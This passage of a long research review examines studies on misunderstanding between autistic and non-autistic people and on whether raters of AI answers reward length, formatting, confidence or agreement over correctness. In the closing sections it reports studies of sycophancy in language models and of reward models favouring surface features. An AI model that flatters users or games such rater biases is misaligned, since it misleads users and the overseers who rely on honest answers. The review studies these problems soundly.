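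However, there were only three chains of each type. A participant who forgets a detail near the start lowers the score of everyone after them, because nobody can pass on a detail they weren't told. One or two forgetful people could therefore make a whole condition look bad.

*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 311 adults in 54 chains of up to six people, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. Each chain passed on a surreal short story and a factual passage about an obscure scientific subject, with 30 details to remember in each. The researchers expected the mixed chains to do worst again.

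For both passages, there was no significant difference between autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains. A non-significant result can simply mean that an experiment was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The results were more probable under a model that ignored chain type than under one that included it, by a factor of 7.91 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely beforehand should now give the model that ignored chain type a probability of about 89% for the story and 99% for the factual passage. These figures depend on standard assumptions about how large a difference would be. Mixed chains could still have a very small disadvantage, but a large one like that of 2020 is hard to reconcile with these results.

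Autistic chains did lose details of the fictional story faster than non-autistic chains, which nobody had predicted. On the fitted curve, a non-autistic chain lost about 9.5 details between the first and the sixth person, and an autistic chain about 12.6. This would fit the deficit view better than Milton's, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the Bayes factor for the same story favoured leaving chain type out of the model. The same difference did not appear for the factual passage.

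Crompton and colleagues think the greater variety of participants may explain why the 2020 result did not recur. The new chains included people of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, and those differences may have obscured the effect of neurotype. The participants were also younger than in 2020. Younger autistic people may do more masking (hiding autistic traits to fit in), which could have helped the mixed chains of autistic and non-autistic people, but the experiment did not measure masking. The simplest explanation is that the difference in 2020 came from a few unusual chains.

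The task also tested only part of what Milton meant. Participants had to remember and repeat facts, and the researchers had deliberately written both passages without social content. Nobody had to work out whether a speaker was annoyed, joking or making a request. The colleague at the desk in the earlier example could have repeated the word "No" accurately and still mistaken what it implied. The replication therefore counts against the idea that mixed pairs lose literal content, but leaves open whether they misjudge each other's intentions. If the same holds for AI ratings, raters may understand the facts in a direct answer and still misjudge its reliability or tone.

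### How comfortable people feel

After each retelling in the 2025 experiment, people rated how enjoyable, easy, successful, friendly and awkward it had been, for a total of up to 500 points. Rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains. People rated the conversation in which they told the passage about 36 points lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic chains, and about 33 points lower in autistic chains. For the conversation in which they listened, the gaps were about 22 and 21 points, and the gap for autistic chains fell just short of significance. Crompton and colleagues conclude that people preferred learning from someone of their own neurotype, but the ratings hardly support that for autistic people, because autistic and mixed chains differed by only one or two points.

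The researchers told about two-thirds of the participants which kind of chain they were in. The others reported less rapport, by about 20 points as listeners and 18 as tellers, although only the listeners' difference was statistically significant. Being told made no clear difference to how many details people passed on. Disclosure seems to have made the conversations more pleasant but not more accurate. Pleasantness and accuracy are also separate questions for someone rating an AI.

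*Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (Foster, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) found more support for the idea that people get on better with others of their own neurotype. In the study, 143 adults built towers in groups of four. Members of all-autistic groups described the interaction as friendlier and more enjoyable than members of mixed groups did. Autistic participants reported less rapport when non-autistic people were present, while non-autistic participants reported similar rapport either way. This fits Milton's view that the majority rarely has reason to notice a misunderstanding, although feeling comfortable with people is different from understanding them.

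Two studies published in 2026 measured the timing of conversation instead of asking people how it felt, and their results conflict. In *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs*, autistic pairs left fewer gaps between turns, and mixed pairs left longer ones. In *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts*, autistic pairs had the longer silences. The second paper cautions against treating a difference in behaviour as a communication difficulty. People may fall silent because they are confused or because they are comfortable taking time to think, so neither study settles whether pairs of the same neurotype understand each other better.

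### What outside observers see

A rater usually observes a conversation rather than taking part in it. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students films of two strangers getting to know each other for five minutes. The films showed 14 non-autistic pairs, 16 autistic pairs and 13 mixed pairs. Each student watched only one type of pair and did not know who was autistic.

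The students' average enjoyment, on a scale from 1 to 8, was 4.8 for non-autistic pairs, 4.2 for autistic pairs and 3.9 for mixed pairs. They also found the mixed conversations less smooth than the non-autistic ones. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that observers notice the double empathy problem. But that interpretation depends on mixed pairs scoring lower than autistic pairs, and the difference between them was not significant. The students may just have enjoyed a conversation less when it included an autistic person.

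Their ratings of individuals support this simpler interpretation. The students rated autistic speakers as more awkward and as less likeable, trustworthy and intelligent, whoever the partner was. Most of these ratings can't be checked for accuracy, but the researchers had estimated the speakers' IQs from a reading test. The averages were 110 for the autistic speakers and 112 for the others, which was not a significant difference. The lower intelligence ratings therefore appear to be mistaken, and they are some of the best evidence that non-autistic people misjudge ability. However, a reading test is only a rough measure of intelligence, and all the speakers were men with an estimated IQ of at least 90.

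The students, who watched the speakers for five minutes, rated them lower on intelligence, trustworthiness and likeability than did the partners who had talked with them for five minutes. The gap was larger for autistic speakers. On a four-point scale, for example, the students rated autistic speakers' intelligence 0.56 points lower than the partners did, and non-autistic speakers' 0.31 points lower. The partners may have been generous out of politeness, so their ratings are not necessarily accurate.

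### The dispute over what the thesis means

These experiments measured very different things: naming an event from a face, following the strength of a feeling, labelling triangles, repeating facts and enjoying company. Researchers have presented all of them as tests of double empathy. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) object to this in *The double empathy problem*. They argue that a psychological theory needs a clear concept, a valid measure and a prediction that data could contradict, each following from the last. On their account, the double empathy problem fails at the first step, because its supporters speak loosely of "disjuncture" and shared understanding without defining empathy.

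As a result, Livingston and colleagues argue, researchers conflate the thesis with other constructs. Psychologists call this the jingle-jangle fallacy, which means using one name for different things or different names for the same thing. For example, lower rapport in mixed pairs supports the thesis only if rapport is a sign of understanding, and in the diffusion chains, rapport differed even though the transfer of information did not. Livingston and colleagues therefore advise against using the thesis in clinics and other practical settings until the theory is stronger.

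*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the critics apply a double standard, because the older hypothesis that autistic people lack empathy is no better defined. An earlier review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research. Measures of empathy also often treat non-autistic behaviour, such as making eye contact, as the sign of empathy, so an autistic person who cares but looks away would score badly for being autistic. The paper also gives weight to autistic people's accounts of easy conversations with one another, and argues that describing autistic people as lacking empathy has harmed them.

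The charge of a double standard is a good argument against treating the deficit view as the safe default, but it does not show that Milton's alternative is right, since both theories could be badly defined. The moral harm of believing that autistic people lack empathy also cannot settle whether mixed pairs misunderstand each other more often. But autistic people's accounts are evidence about comfort and ease, which are part of what Milton was describing and which a laboratory task about a surreal story could easily miss.

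The two sides disagree most about how well autistic people understand each other. Livingston and colleagues cite studies in which autistic people had trouble doing so. Bollen and van Grunsven answer that autistic people grow up among non-autistic people and absorb their norms, so they may apply those norms to each other. According to Bollen and van Grunsven, both sides accept that non-autistic people have difficulty empathising with autistic people.

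In *All the workplace is a stage*, Reed and Vogus (2026) give the same answer, with an example from Reed's working life. Reed, who is autistic, met an autistic colleague to find out why a set of company figures didn't add up. She had learned from experience to begin meetings with small talk and a friendly tone. Her colleague, who was under pressure, gave one-word answers and went straight to the problem. Reed took this as dismissive and uncaring, and he may have found her questions inefficient and accusatory. This is one person's recollection, and she could only infer what he thought. But it describes an autistic person misreading a direct style because she had learned to expect warmth, and an autistic rater could misread an AI's answer for the same reason.

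This defence could make the thesis impossible to disprove, because its supporters could count good understanding between autistic pairs as evidence for it and attribute poor understanding to learned norms. They therefore need to say when autistic pairs should have an advantage. Crompton and colleagues suggest measuring how much participants mask, and Reed and Vogus suggest changing the norms of the setting to see whether understanding improves. If autistic pairs still did no better than mixed pairs when nobody felt pressure to mask, supporters could no longer attribute the result to learned norms.

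Milton and other supporters answered the critics in 2026 by denying that the thesis implies easy understanding between autistic people. Reed and Vogus quote an earlier statement by Milton and colleagues that autistic strangers would not automatically connect "any more than two random non-autistic people would". This clarification is reasonable and fits the finding that autistic and non-autistic chains performed similarly. But it doesn't explain why the mixed chains did just as well in 2025, since a problem between differently disposed people should have shown up in those chains.

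### Which parts of the thesis stand

Misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs both ways, at least in Britain and the United States. The claim that non-autistic people misjudge autistic people has the best support. It holds across silent reactions, spoken stories, animations and ratings of intelligence, although most of the judges were British or American and several experiments used few speakers. A large older literature covers autistic people misreading non-autistic people.

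The evidence that people understand others of their own neurotype better is much weaker. Autistic people sometimes feel more comfortable with one another, but the experiments with judges from both groups did not find that they read one another better. In the largest test of passing on information, mixed groups did no worse than matched ones. These results don't rule out an advantage for matched pairs in ordinary conversation, where people interrupt, hint and ask what the other person meant. Mismatch between neurotypes therefore remains one possible cause of the misunderstanding, alongside unusual behaviour that confuses everyone and prejudice against people who seem odd.

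The first premise of the norms account can therefore stand. But its prediction about autistic raters also requires them to be less prone to the same mistake, and the British animation scores were too uncertain to show whether they are. Crompton and colleagues also cite evidence that autistic observers, like non-autistic ones, rate autistic adults in videos less favourably than other adults. Nearly all the misjudgements in these experiments began with a face, a voice or a movement, which a written answer from an AI doesn't have.

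## Whether bias against autistic speakers survives when only the words remain

The norms account holds only if wording alone can mislead people. Researchers can test this by showing some raters a video of a person talking and giving others only a transcript.

### Ten seconds in five formats

Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, made this comparison with 40 adults, half of them autistic. The two groups were similar in age and IQ, and each had 17 men and 3 women. Each person recorded a one-minute mock audition for a reality or game show. The researchers took the first ten seconds after any greeting and made five versions: film with sound, silent film, sound alone, a still image and a transcript.

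They then asked 214 students to judge all 40 people, without mentioning autism. Each student judged them in only one format and answered ten questions about each person on a scale from 0 to 3. Six were about the person's attractiveness, awkwardness, intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness and dominance. The other four were about how willing the student was to live near the person, spend free time with them, sit next to them and start a conversation.

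Across all formats, the autistic people averaged 1.46 and the non-autistic people 1.76. The autistic people scored significantly lower in film with sound, silent film, audio alone and a still image. In the transcripts, they scored 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.32). Sasson and colleagues concluded that "style, not substance" drives the negative impressions.

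The students also did not rate the autistic people significantly lower on trustworthiness (a gap of 0.04 standard deviations) or intelligence (0.26), while the gap for awkwardness was almost 3. Trustworthiness and intelligence are closer than awkwardness to what a rater of AI answers has to judge. But these figures average all five formats, so they don't show how readers of the transcripts rated the speakers. They also conflict with Jones and colleagues, who found lower ratings on both qualities.

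The transcript experiment is too small to rule out an effect of the words. It compares 20 people with 20 others, and people make different impressions for many reasons besides autism. More student raters would make each speaker's average score more precise but would not add speakers. The 95% interval around the gap of 0.29 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so readers might slightly prefer autistic people's words or mark them down heavily. If the true gap were half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, an experiment like this would miss it about two times in three. The researchers had calculated in advance that 160 participants would be enough, but they were counting raters, whereas the test compared speakers.

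The experiment does support a weaker conclusion, that removing the face and voice narrowed the gap without closing it. The gap varied between formats by more than chance would explain, and the autistic people's average rose from 1.36 on film with sound to 1.50 in sound alone and 1.59 in transcripts. Students also found non-autistic people less likeable and intelligent in transcripts than in silent film.

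### Transcripts that readers still marked down

Later experiments found that raters judged autistic speakers less favourably even from text alone. *Negative first impression judgements of autistic children by non-autistic adults* (Boucher, Lukacs and colleagues, 2023) used the same five formats to present 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic children, aged 6 to 11, describing their favourite things. The 61 students who read transcripts rated the autistic children as more awkward, less trustworthy and less likeable, and were less willing to spend time with them. Students who saw still images rated the two groups about equally, the reverse of the pattern for adult speakers.

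The statistical test compared each student's average ratings of the two groups of children. The result therefore suggests that other students would react to these 30 transcripts in the same way. It may not hold for transcripts from other autistic children, because a few unusual children could have produced the difference.

The transcripts also kept every "umm", false start and mispronunciation, such as "fright" for "fight". Boucher and colleagues suggest that readers may have noticed a less coherent story or an unusual use of fillers. A chatbot's text rarely has such flaws. The researchers left out 12 autistic and 5 non-autistic children who did not produce at least eight seconds of nearly continuous speech. This excluded the tersest children, whose speech was probably closest to the direct style.

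The clearest evidence about adults comes from job interviews. In *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers* (Maras, Norris and colleagues, 2020), 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults answered seven standard interview questions. Four professionals with recruiting experience read the transcripts without knowing who was autistic. On average, they rated the autistic candidates' answers 3.41 out of 5 and the non-autistic candidates' 3.91, a gap of about one standard deviation. This is more than three times the gap in the audition transcripts, perhaps because whole interviews gave readers much more to judge.

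The recruiters' comments suggest they were reacting largely to content. They asked for more relevant detail 125 times for autistic candidates and 60 times for the others. They asked for examples, or better use of them, 130 times for autistic candidates and 90 times for the others. They rarely complained of over-literal answers, doing so 6 times for autistic candidates and 3 times for the others. The autistic candidates may also have had less recent experience to describe, since only one had a full-time job, compared with 11 of the others. The groups also differed in gender, with 10 women among the autistic candidates and 20 among the others.

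About six months later, most of the candidates returned for a second interview with clearer questions. For example, the interviewer asked what the candidate's main strengths were and then how they had used them at work or in education, instead of asking "What are some of your strengths?" Everyone's answers improved, but the autistic candidates' improved more. Among those who returned, the gap fell from 0.85 to 0.62 standard deviations, just short of significance (p = 0.055). Clearer questions could hardly have narrowed the gap if the recruiters had been undervaluing equally good answers, so at least part of the original gap was in the answers themselves, because some candidates had not realized what the interviewer wanted to know when a question was vague.

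In their overall impressions, the recruiters found the autistic candidates less confident, less likeable, poorer at communicating and harder to work with, but did not rate them significantly lower on knowledge, competence or intelligence. The gap was largest for ease of working together (2.08 compared with 2.75). The recruiters might have misread a plain manner, but nobody checked how easy the candidates were to work with.

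Norris, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of autistic and non-autistic adults in employment interviews*, compared films of interviews with transcripts. According to a summary by Logos, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, non-autistic candidates seemed more confident and better at communicating on film than in text, while autistic candidates did not. As in the auditions, part of the gap on film arose because delivery raised the ratings of non-autistic candidates. Norris and colleagues suggest that recruiters might use transcripts to concentrate on the answers. The comparison was small, with 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic candidates.

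### Two meanings of style

Sasson and colleagues use "style" for what a transcript leaves out, such as voice, face, posture and clothes, and "substance" for the words. But words also have a style. The direct and warm answers about the student's survey differ only in wording, which Sasson and colleagues would count as substance. Their conclusion therefore does not support the idea that raters penalise an AI's directness. The transcript result is slight evidence against that idea, but each transcript covered only ten seconds of an audition, perhaps 25 or 30 words, in which the speaker had no request to refuse and no criticism to soften.

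Other studies of "style" are even further from written answers. In *The relationship between autistic traits, expressiveness, readability and social perceptions* (Alkhaldi, Sheppard and colleagues, 2024), a researcher secretly filmed 60 students, nine of them with an autism diagnosis, in situations such as receiving a gift or being told that they had done badly on a puzzle. Viewers watched the films without sound, so their judgements did not depend on anything the students said. They liked students with more autistic traits less, which Alkhaldi and colleagues attributed to those students being less expressive.

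Logos and colleagues tested whether autistic adults' words differ by inviting 43 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults to a text chatroom about hacking, where two scripted characters exchanged sarcastic remarks. A researcher then interviewed each participant by video, in the style of a police interview. The autistic adults took more of the chatroom remarks literally, but averaged only 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.31 for the others. They also paused longer when it was their turn to speak. Neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of behaviours tested. The groups did not differ clearly in how often they went off the subject, used filler words or said something inappropriate. If this is typical, a reader of such transcripts would find few differences in wording to react to.

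A better way to isolate wording is to have the same people perform different scripts. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* (McGuinness, Abbot-Smith and Gambi, 2024) did this with child actors. In some recordings, one speaker gave irrelevant replies, such as mentioning overdue library books when the other had just talked about a new restaurant. In others, the replies were relevant but came after a three-second pause. The listeners, 36 autistic and 36 non-autistic children aged 9 to 13, rated how much they and other people would like the speaker.

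Irrelevant replies lowered the average rating from 74 to 42 out of 100, while pauses lowered it only to 62. The autistic children marked down irrelevant replies as severely as the non-autistic children did, although they gave more such replies themselves in conversation with an experimenter (9% compared with 3%). People who often communicate in a certain way therefore don't necessarily like it in others. This counts against the norms account's prediction about autistic raters. But an irrelevant reply is a failure of content, and a direct reply can still be relevant. Replacing the irrelevant replies in the scripts with blunt ones would test the prediction much more closely.

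Boucher and colleagues' results are more favourable to the norms account. Students with more autistic traits showed less bias against the autistic children (a correlation of −0.28), while those who considered themselves more socially skilled showed more (0.31). But the correlations combine all five formats, and the researchers excluded the few students who reported being autistic.

Even a perfect transcript of speech differs from written text, because a writer has time to revise and decides whether to include a greeting, an apology or an exclamation mark. Those choices distinguish the direct answer about the survey from the warm one. A PubMed search found no study in which people rated emails or messages by autistic adults. Logos and colleagues had participants type a reply in the chatroom but analysed only the spoken interviews. Haroon and colleagues' experiment is still the nearest test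 of blunt and literal text, but it had no human judges.

### Judging people who are telling the truth

Someone who believes an honest person is lying is mistaken, whereas a low likeability score can be a matter of taste. Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, tested for this mistake with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults. Each participant was left alone with an envelope containing $20 and told not to take it and to answer truthfully afterwards. An interviewer then asked on camera whether they had taken the money, and all 59 truthfully said they had not.

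The researchers recruited 1,410 people online, and each watched one interview. About half rated whether the speaker was lying, on a scale from 2 to 12, and the rest rated the speaker's credibility. Autistic speakers scored 0.86 points higher for deception, 2.49 points lower for competence (on a scale from 5 to 35) and 1.91 points lower for character (on a scale from 6 to 42). All the speakers had told the truth, so the extra suspicion was mistaken, though it amounted to less than a tenth of the scale.

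When the researchers asked for reasons, 28% of those judging truthfulness mentioned that the speaker looked away and 15% mentioned body movements. Only 2 people out of 713 mentioned a literal reply to a figure of speech. But looking away doesn't explain the gap either, because the autistic speakers did not look away significantly more than the others, and speakers who looked away more did not seem more deceptive. The raters may not have known what made them suspicious. Trainee psychologists who watched the films thought the autistic speakers were more likely to have a mental or developmental condition. This impression was linked to the lower ratings for competence and character, though not clearly to suspicion of lying. *Community newsletter* (Coombs, 2021) collected reactions, including one from a neuroscience student who asked about tone of voice, which the researchers had not measured.

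This is good evidence that people misjudge honest autistic speakers, but not that the speakers' words mislead people, because the raters also saw and heard the speakers. The groups also differed in other ways. All the non-autistic speakers were university students, and about half were women, compared with 9 of the 30 autistic speakers.

The setting may also matter. Lim and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 experiment in which mock jurors found autistic and non-autistic witnesses equally credible. Those witnesses described a first-aid incident without being questioned and had no obvious reason to lie. Unusual behaviour may make people suspicious mainly when they are already looking for a lie. Three later experiments, in *The effect of autistic behaviors on evaluations of deception*, used interviews about the speaker's life rather than about a possible theft. Speakers seemed more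 deceptive and less credible when they showed behaviours common among autistic people, but the effects were weak. Two of the five behaviours, misunderstanding figures of speech and talking at length, would remain in a transcript. The other three were looking away, repetitive movements and flat emotion, so the overall result does not show how much the words contributed.

*Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations* found that autistic adults did not report being more willing to lie than non-autistic adults. Their average was slightly lower, but not significantly. The study therefore gives no reason to be more suspicious of autistic people, though it relied on self-reports, which may be inaccurate when the subject is lying.

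Every speaker in the envelope experiment was honest, so it also can't show whether raters are worse at telling truth from lies when the speaker is autistic. Raters might instead be more suspicious of autistic speakers, whether or not those speakers are lying. Including liars would distinguish these possibilities.

### Telling raters about autism

After the first round of judgements, Lim and colleagues asked each rater to suppose that the speaker was autistic and judge the same film again, even when the speaker was not autistic. The table shows the gap between the autistic and non-autistic speakers' average ratings in each round.

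| Judgement | First rating | After raters heard about autism |
|---|---|---|
| Deception (2–12) | 0.86 higher | 0.20 higher, not significant |
| Competence (5–35) | 2.49 lower | 1.57 lower |
| Character (6–42) | 1.91 lower | 0.48 lower, not significant |

Lim and colleagues had predicted this from attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour. Someone who sees a person fidget may decide the cause is lying. Knowing that the person is autistic gives them another explanation, so lying seems less likely. This fits the results for deception and character, but a substantial gap in competence ratings remained, perhaps because raters thought of autism as a reason for low ability. The raters may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, since they made the second judgement straight after the first.

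A label could make raters more lenient without making them more accurate. The envelope experiment can't distinguish leniency from accuracy, because believing everyone was the correct response. *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews* (Norris, Prosser and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which a non-autistic actor got better ratings after claiming to be autistic, although the claim gave raters no true information about him. In the 2025 chain experiment, disclosure improved rapport but not the transfer of information, which is also compatible with leniency.

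Norris and colleagues' own experiment used films of 14 autistic job candidates. Raters who knew the diagnosis gave higher scores on all nine qualities than raters who did not, including intelligence (3.41 versus 2.10). Adding an explanation of how autism affects communication made no further difference. But the raters who did not know the diagnosis came from an earlier study, so the researchers had not randomly assigned raters to the groups.

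The published scores also don't fit a single five-point scale, because some candidates averaged 0 without the label and others averaged above 4.6 with it. The earlier study may have used a scale from 0 to 4 and the later one a scale from 1 to 5. If so, one point of every increase is an artefact, and the label raised scores by about 0.2 to 0.6 points instead of 1.2 to 1.6.

Disclosing an autism diagnosis doesn't always help. Norris and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which disclosure made one autistic child witness more credible but not another, whose autistic behaviour was more noticeable. Disclosure may also matter less to autistic raters. In a study that McGuinness and colleagues describe, it improved non-autistic people's impressions of autistic speakers but did not change those of autistic people. Both groups had given similar ratings for traits such as intelligence, but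 the autistic raters' ratings did not affect whether they wanted to meet the speaker again.

More exposure to autistic people does not reliably reduce bias. In another of Sasson and colleagues' experiments, 37 students saw ten different photographs of each person, and their ratings stayed the same. Boucher and colleagues found less bias among students whose past contact with autistic people had been pleasant, but no significant link between bias and the amount of contact. Less prejudiced people may find such contact more pleasant, so this result does not show that pleasant contact reduces bias.

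Training has had some success. Logos and colleagues cite experiments in which teaching people about autistic behaviour made them judge autistic suspects less harshly. *How Long Does it Last* reports that neurodiversity training still had benefits when members of the public rated job candidates two weeks later, and when students did so two months later. All these raters also knew each candidate's diagnosis, so the result applies to training combined with disclosure. Boucher and colleagues warn that education may improve the attitudes people express more than their immediate reactions, which could matter for raters who work quickly.

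A company could tell its raters that a bare "No" from a chat model is not a sign of irritation or carelessness, though it can't tell them the model has a diagnosis. If the instruction corrected a misreading, raters would trust correct direct answers more, but not wrong ones.

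## Whether raters reward length, confidence and agreement over correctness

According to the shortcut account, raters who can't fully check an answer judge it by what they can see. Since 2023, researchers have measured how far this holds for length, layout, confidence and agreement with the user. Some studied people's choices and others studied reward models. The two sets of findings need separate treatment because a reward model can favour a feature much more strongly than the people whose choices it learned from.

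### Length and layout

Raters' supposed preference for long answers, the best known of these biases, is sometimes tiny. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 pairs in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the better of two answers. The chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Tone mattered even less. Being chosen correlated at about 0.017 with positive sentiment and about −0.007 with politeness markers.

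If raters generally penalised answers for lacking courtesies, polite answers should have won more often than they did. This is evidence against the norms account, but the analysis could have missed an effect for several reasons. In most pairs the two answers were nearly the same length and similar in tone, so raters had little difference to react to. The dataset also mixes ordinary requests for help with requests for harmful advice. A friendly, detailed reply may win in the first case and lose in the second, and the two effects would cancel out. Counting polite words also misses much of what makes an answer warm.

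Oprea and Bâra conclude that such features have little influence separately but may matter in combination. When they gave their best model four extra measurements (length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the question), its accuracy at identifying the chosen answer rose from 72% to 83%. The four measurements did not include sentiment or politeness, so this improvement does not show whether courtesy matters.

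Layout has a larger effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time. An answer with technical jargon won 54.4% of the time against one without. But an answer with a list may also be better thought out, and one with jargon may come from a more capable model.

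To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, they slightly preferred the version without the added feature (a correlation of −0.12). The exception was lists, which people chose about as often as reward models did. However, the rewriting was heavy-handed. In one example, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training". People may reject padding like this and still favour a longer answer that reads well.

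Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that they do. On this website, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving one strength score to each model instead of a reward to each answer. A model could climb the ranking by writing longer answers with more formatting. In 2024 three of the site's researchers, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, described a correction called style control in a post entitled *Does style matter?* They added four terms to the formula:

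P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each x is the difference between their answers in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each w is the weight voters give to that feature. The statisticians estimate the weights and strengths together. They can separate them because the difference in length between the two models' answers varies from vote to vote. If a model wins more often when its answer is much longer, length gets a positive weight and the model gets less credit for those wins.

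Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.41. If the stronger model's answers are usually one unit longer and the weight for length is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of the difference and 0.16 remains. With answers of equal length, the stronger model would win about 54% of votes.

In the Arena's votes, length had by far the largest weight of the four features. Voters see answers from different models, which vary more in length than most pairs in HH-RLHF. This may make the effect of length easier to see. Style control doesn't show that the voters were wrong, because a longer answer may contain a useful example, and the adjustment removes the credit for that too. The four features also don't include tone or confidence, so a warm or confident answer would keep any advantage it got from them.

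### Assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came close to the test described earlier, in which raters judge the accuracy of answers that researchers know to be right or wrong. The researchers told language models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves.

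The crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in general, but more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They misread the cautious answers as having more errors than the models' ordinary answers, when by the researchers' count the cautious answers had fewer.

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The instruction to sound cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison, but including them did not change the conclusions much.

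Another of their experiments suggests how disliking an answer can lead raters to misread it. As an attention check, they included some answers that a model had written for a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it. If so, a rater who dislikes the direct answer in the earlier example, as Ben does, could come to share Anna's false belief about its advice.

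One group of raters scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, while another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may care about facts but miss factual errors, which take more work to find than refusals. Assertiveness correlated strongly with the overall score (0.68), though better answers may have sounded more assertive.

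These findings give no reason to expect raters to penalize the direct style. The answers that raters trusted too little were hesitant, while the direct answer about the student's survey, with its flat "No", is assertive.

### Expressed uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters penalised doubt but did not reward added certainty. They searched four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, for expressions of uncertainty such as "I think" and expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and plain texts had a similar advantage over emphatic ones.

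Raters can have good reason to mark down answers that express doubt. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models a multiple-choice test, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed uncertainty. A rater who can't check the facts therefore does better to trust the unhedged answer. The comparison of preference data did not hold correctness constant, so part of the penalty for hedging may have been for being wrong. Even a reasonable penalty has a drawback, though, because a model that learns to avoid hedging will also stop warning users when it is unsure.

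An experiment on trust in the same paper is more relevant to the direct style. Researchers showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", but not the answer itself. People then decided whether to rely on the AI's answer or look the answer up later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They relied on the AI as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is" as after an emphatic one.

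These participants did not take plainness as a sign of carelessness. That goes against the norms account, but the test was limited because a question about a capital city calls for no tact. The experiment also had no warm version, and people might react differently to a plainly worded refusal or criticism.

In a follow-up, people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. In the first 20 rounds, some people saw five wrong answers worded confidently, while others saw five right answers worded hesitantly. In the remaining rounds, the AI's wording matched its accuracy. When the wording was reliable, people who had seen the hesitant right answers decided correctly 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had seen the confident wrong answers. People found it hard to recover from the AI's misplaced confidence even with feedback, which raters seldom get.

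### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, is the most studied of these biases. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. It estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer when the other features were equal. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, but being truthful also helped.

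The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two kinds of reply to a user who believed one. One kind agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained the error. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. Flattery can't easily explain their mistakes, because the model was agreeing with the user rather than the crowdworkers. Some may have shared the misconception, and others may have found a well-written falsehood convincing. Both explanations fit the shortcut account better than the norms account.

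Later work found similarly small effects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues of social sycophancy, which includes flattering and validating the user as well as endorsing factual mistakes. In four datasets, the preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

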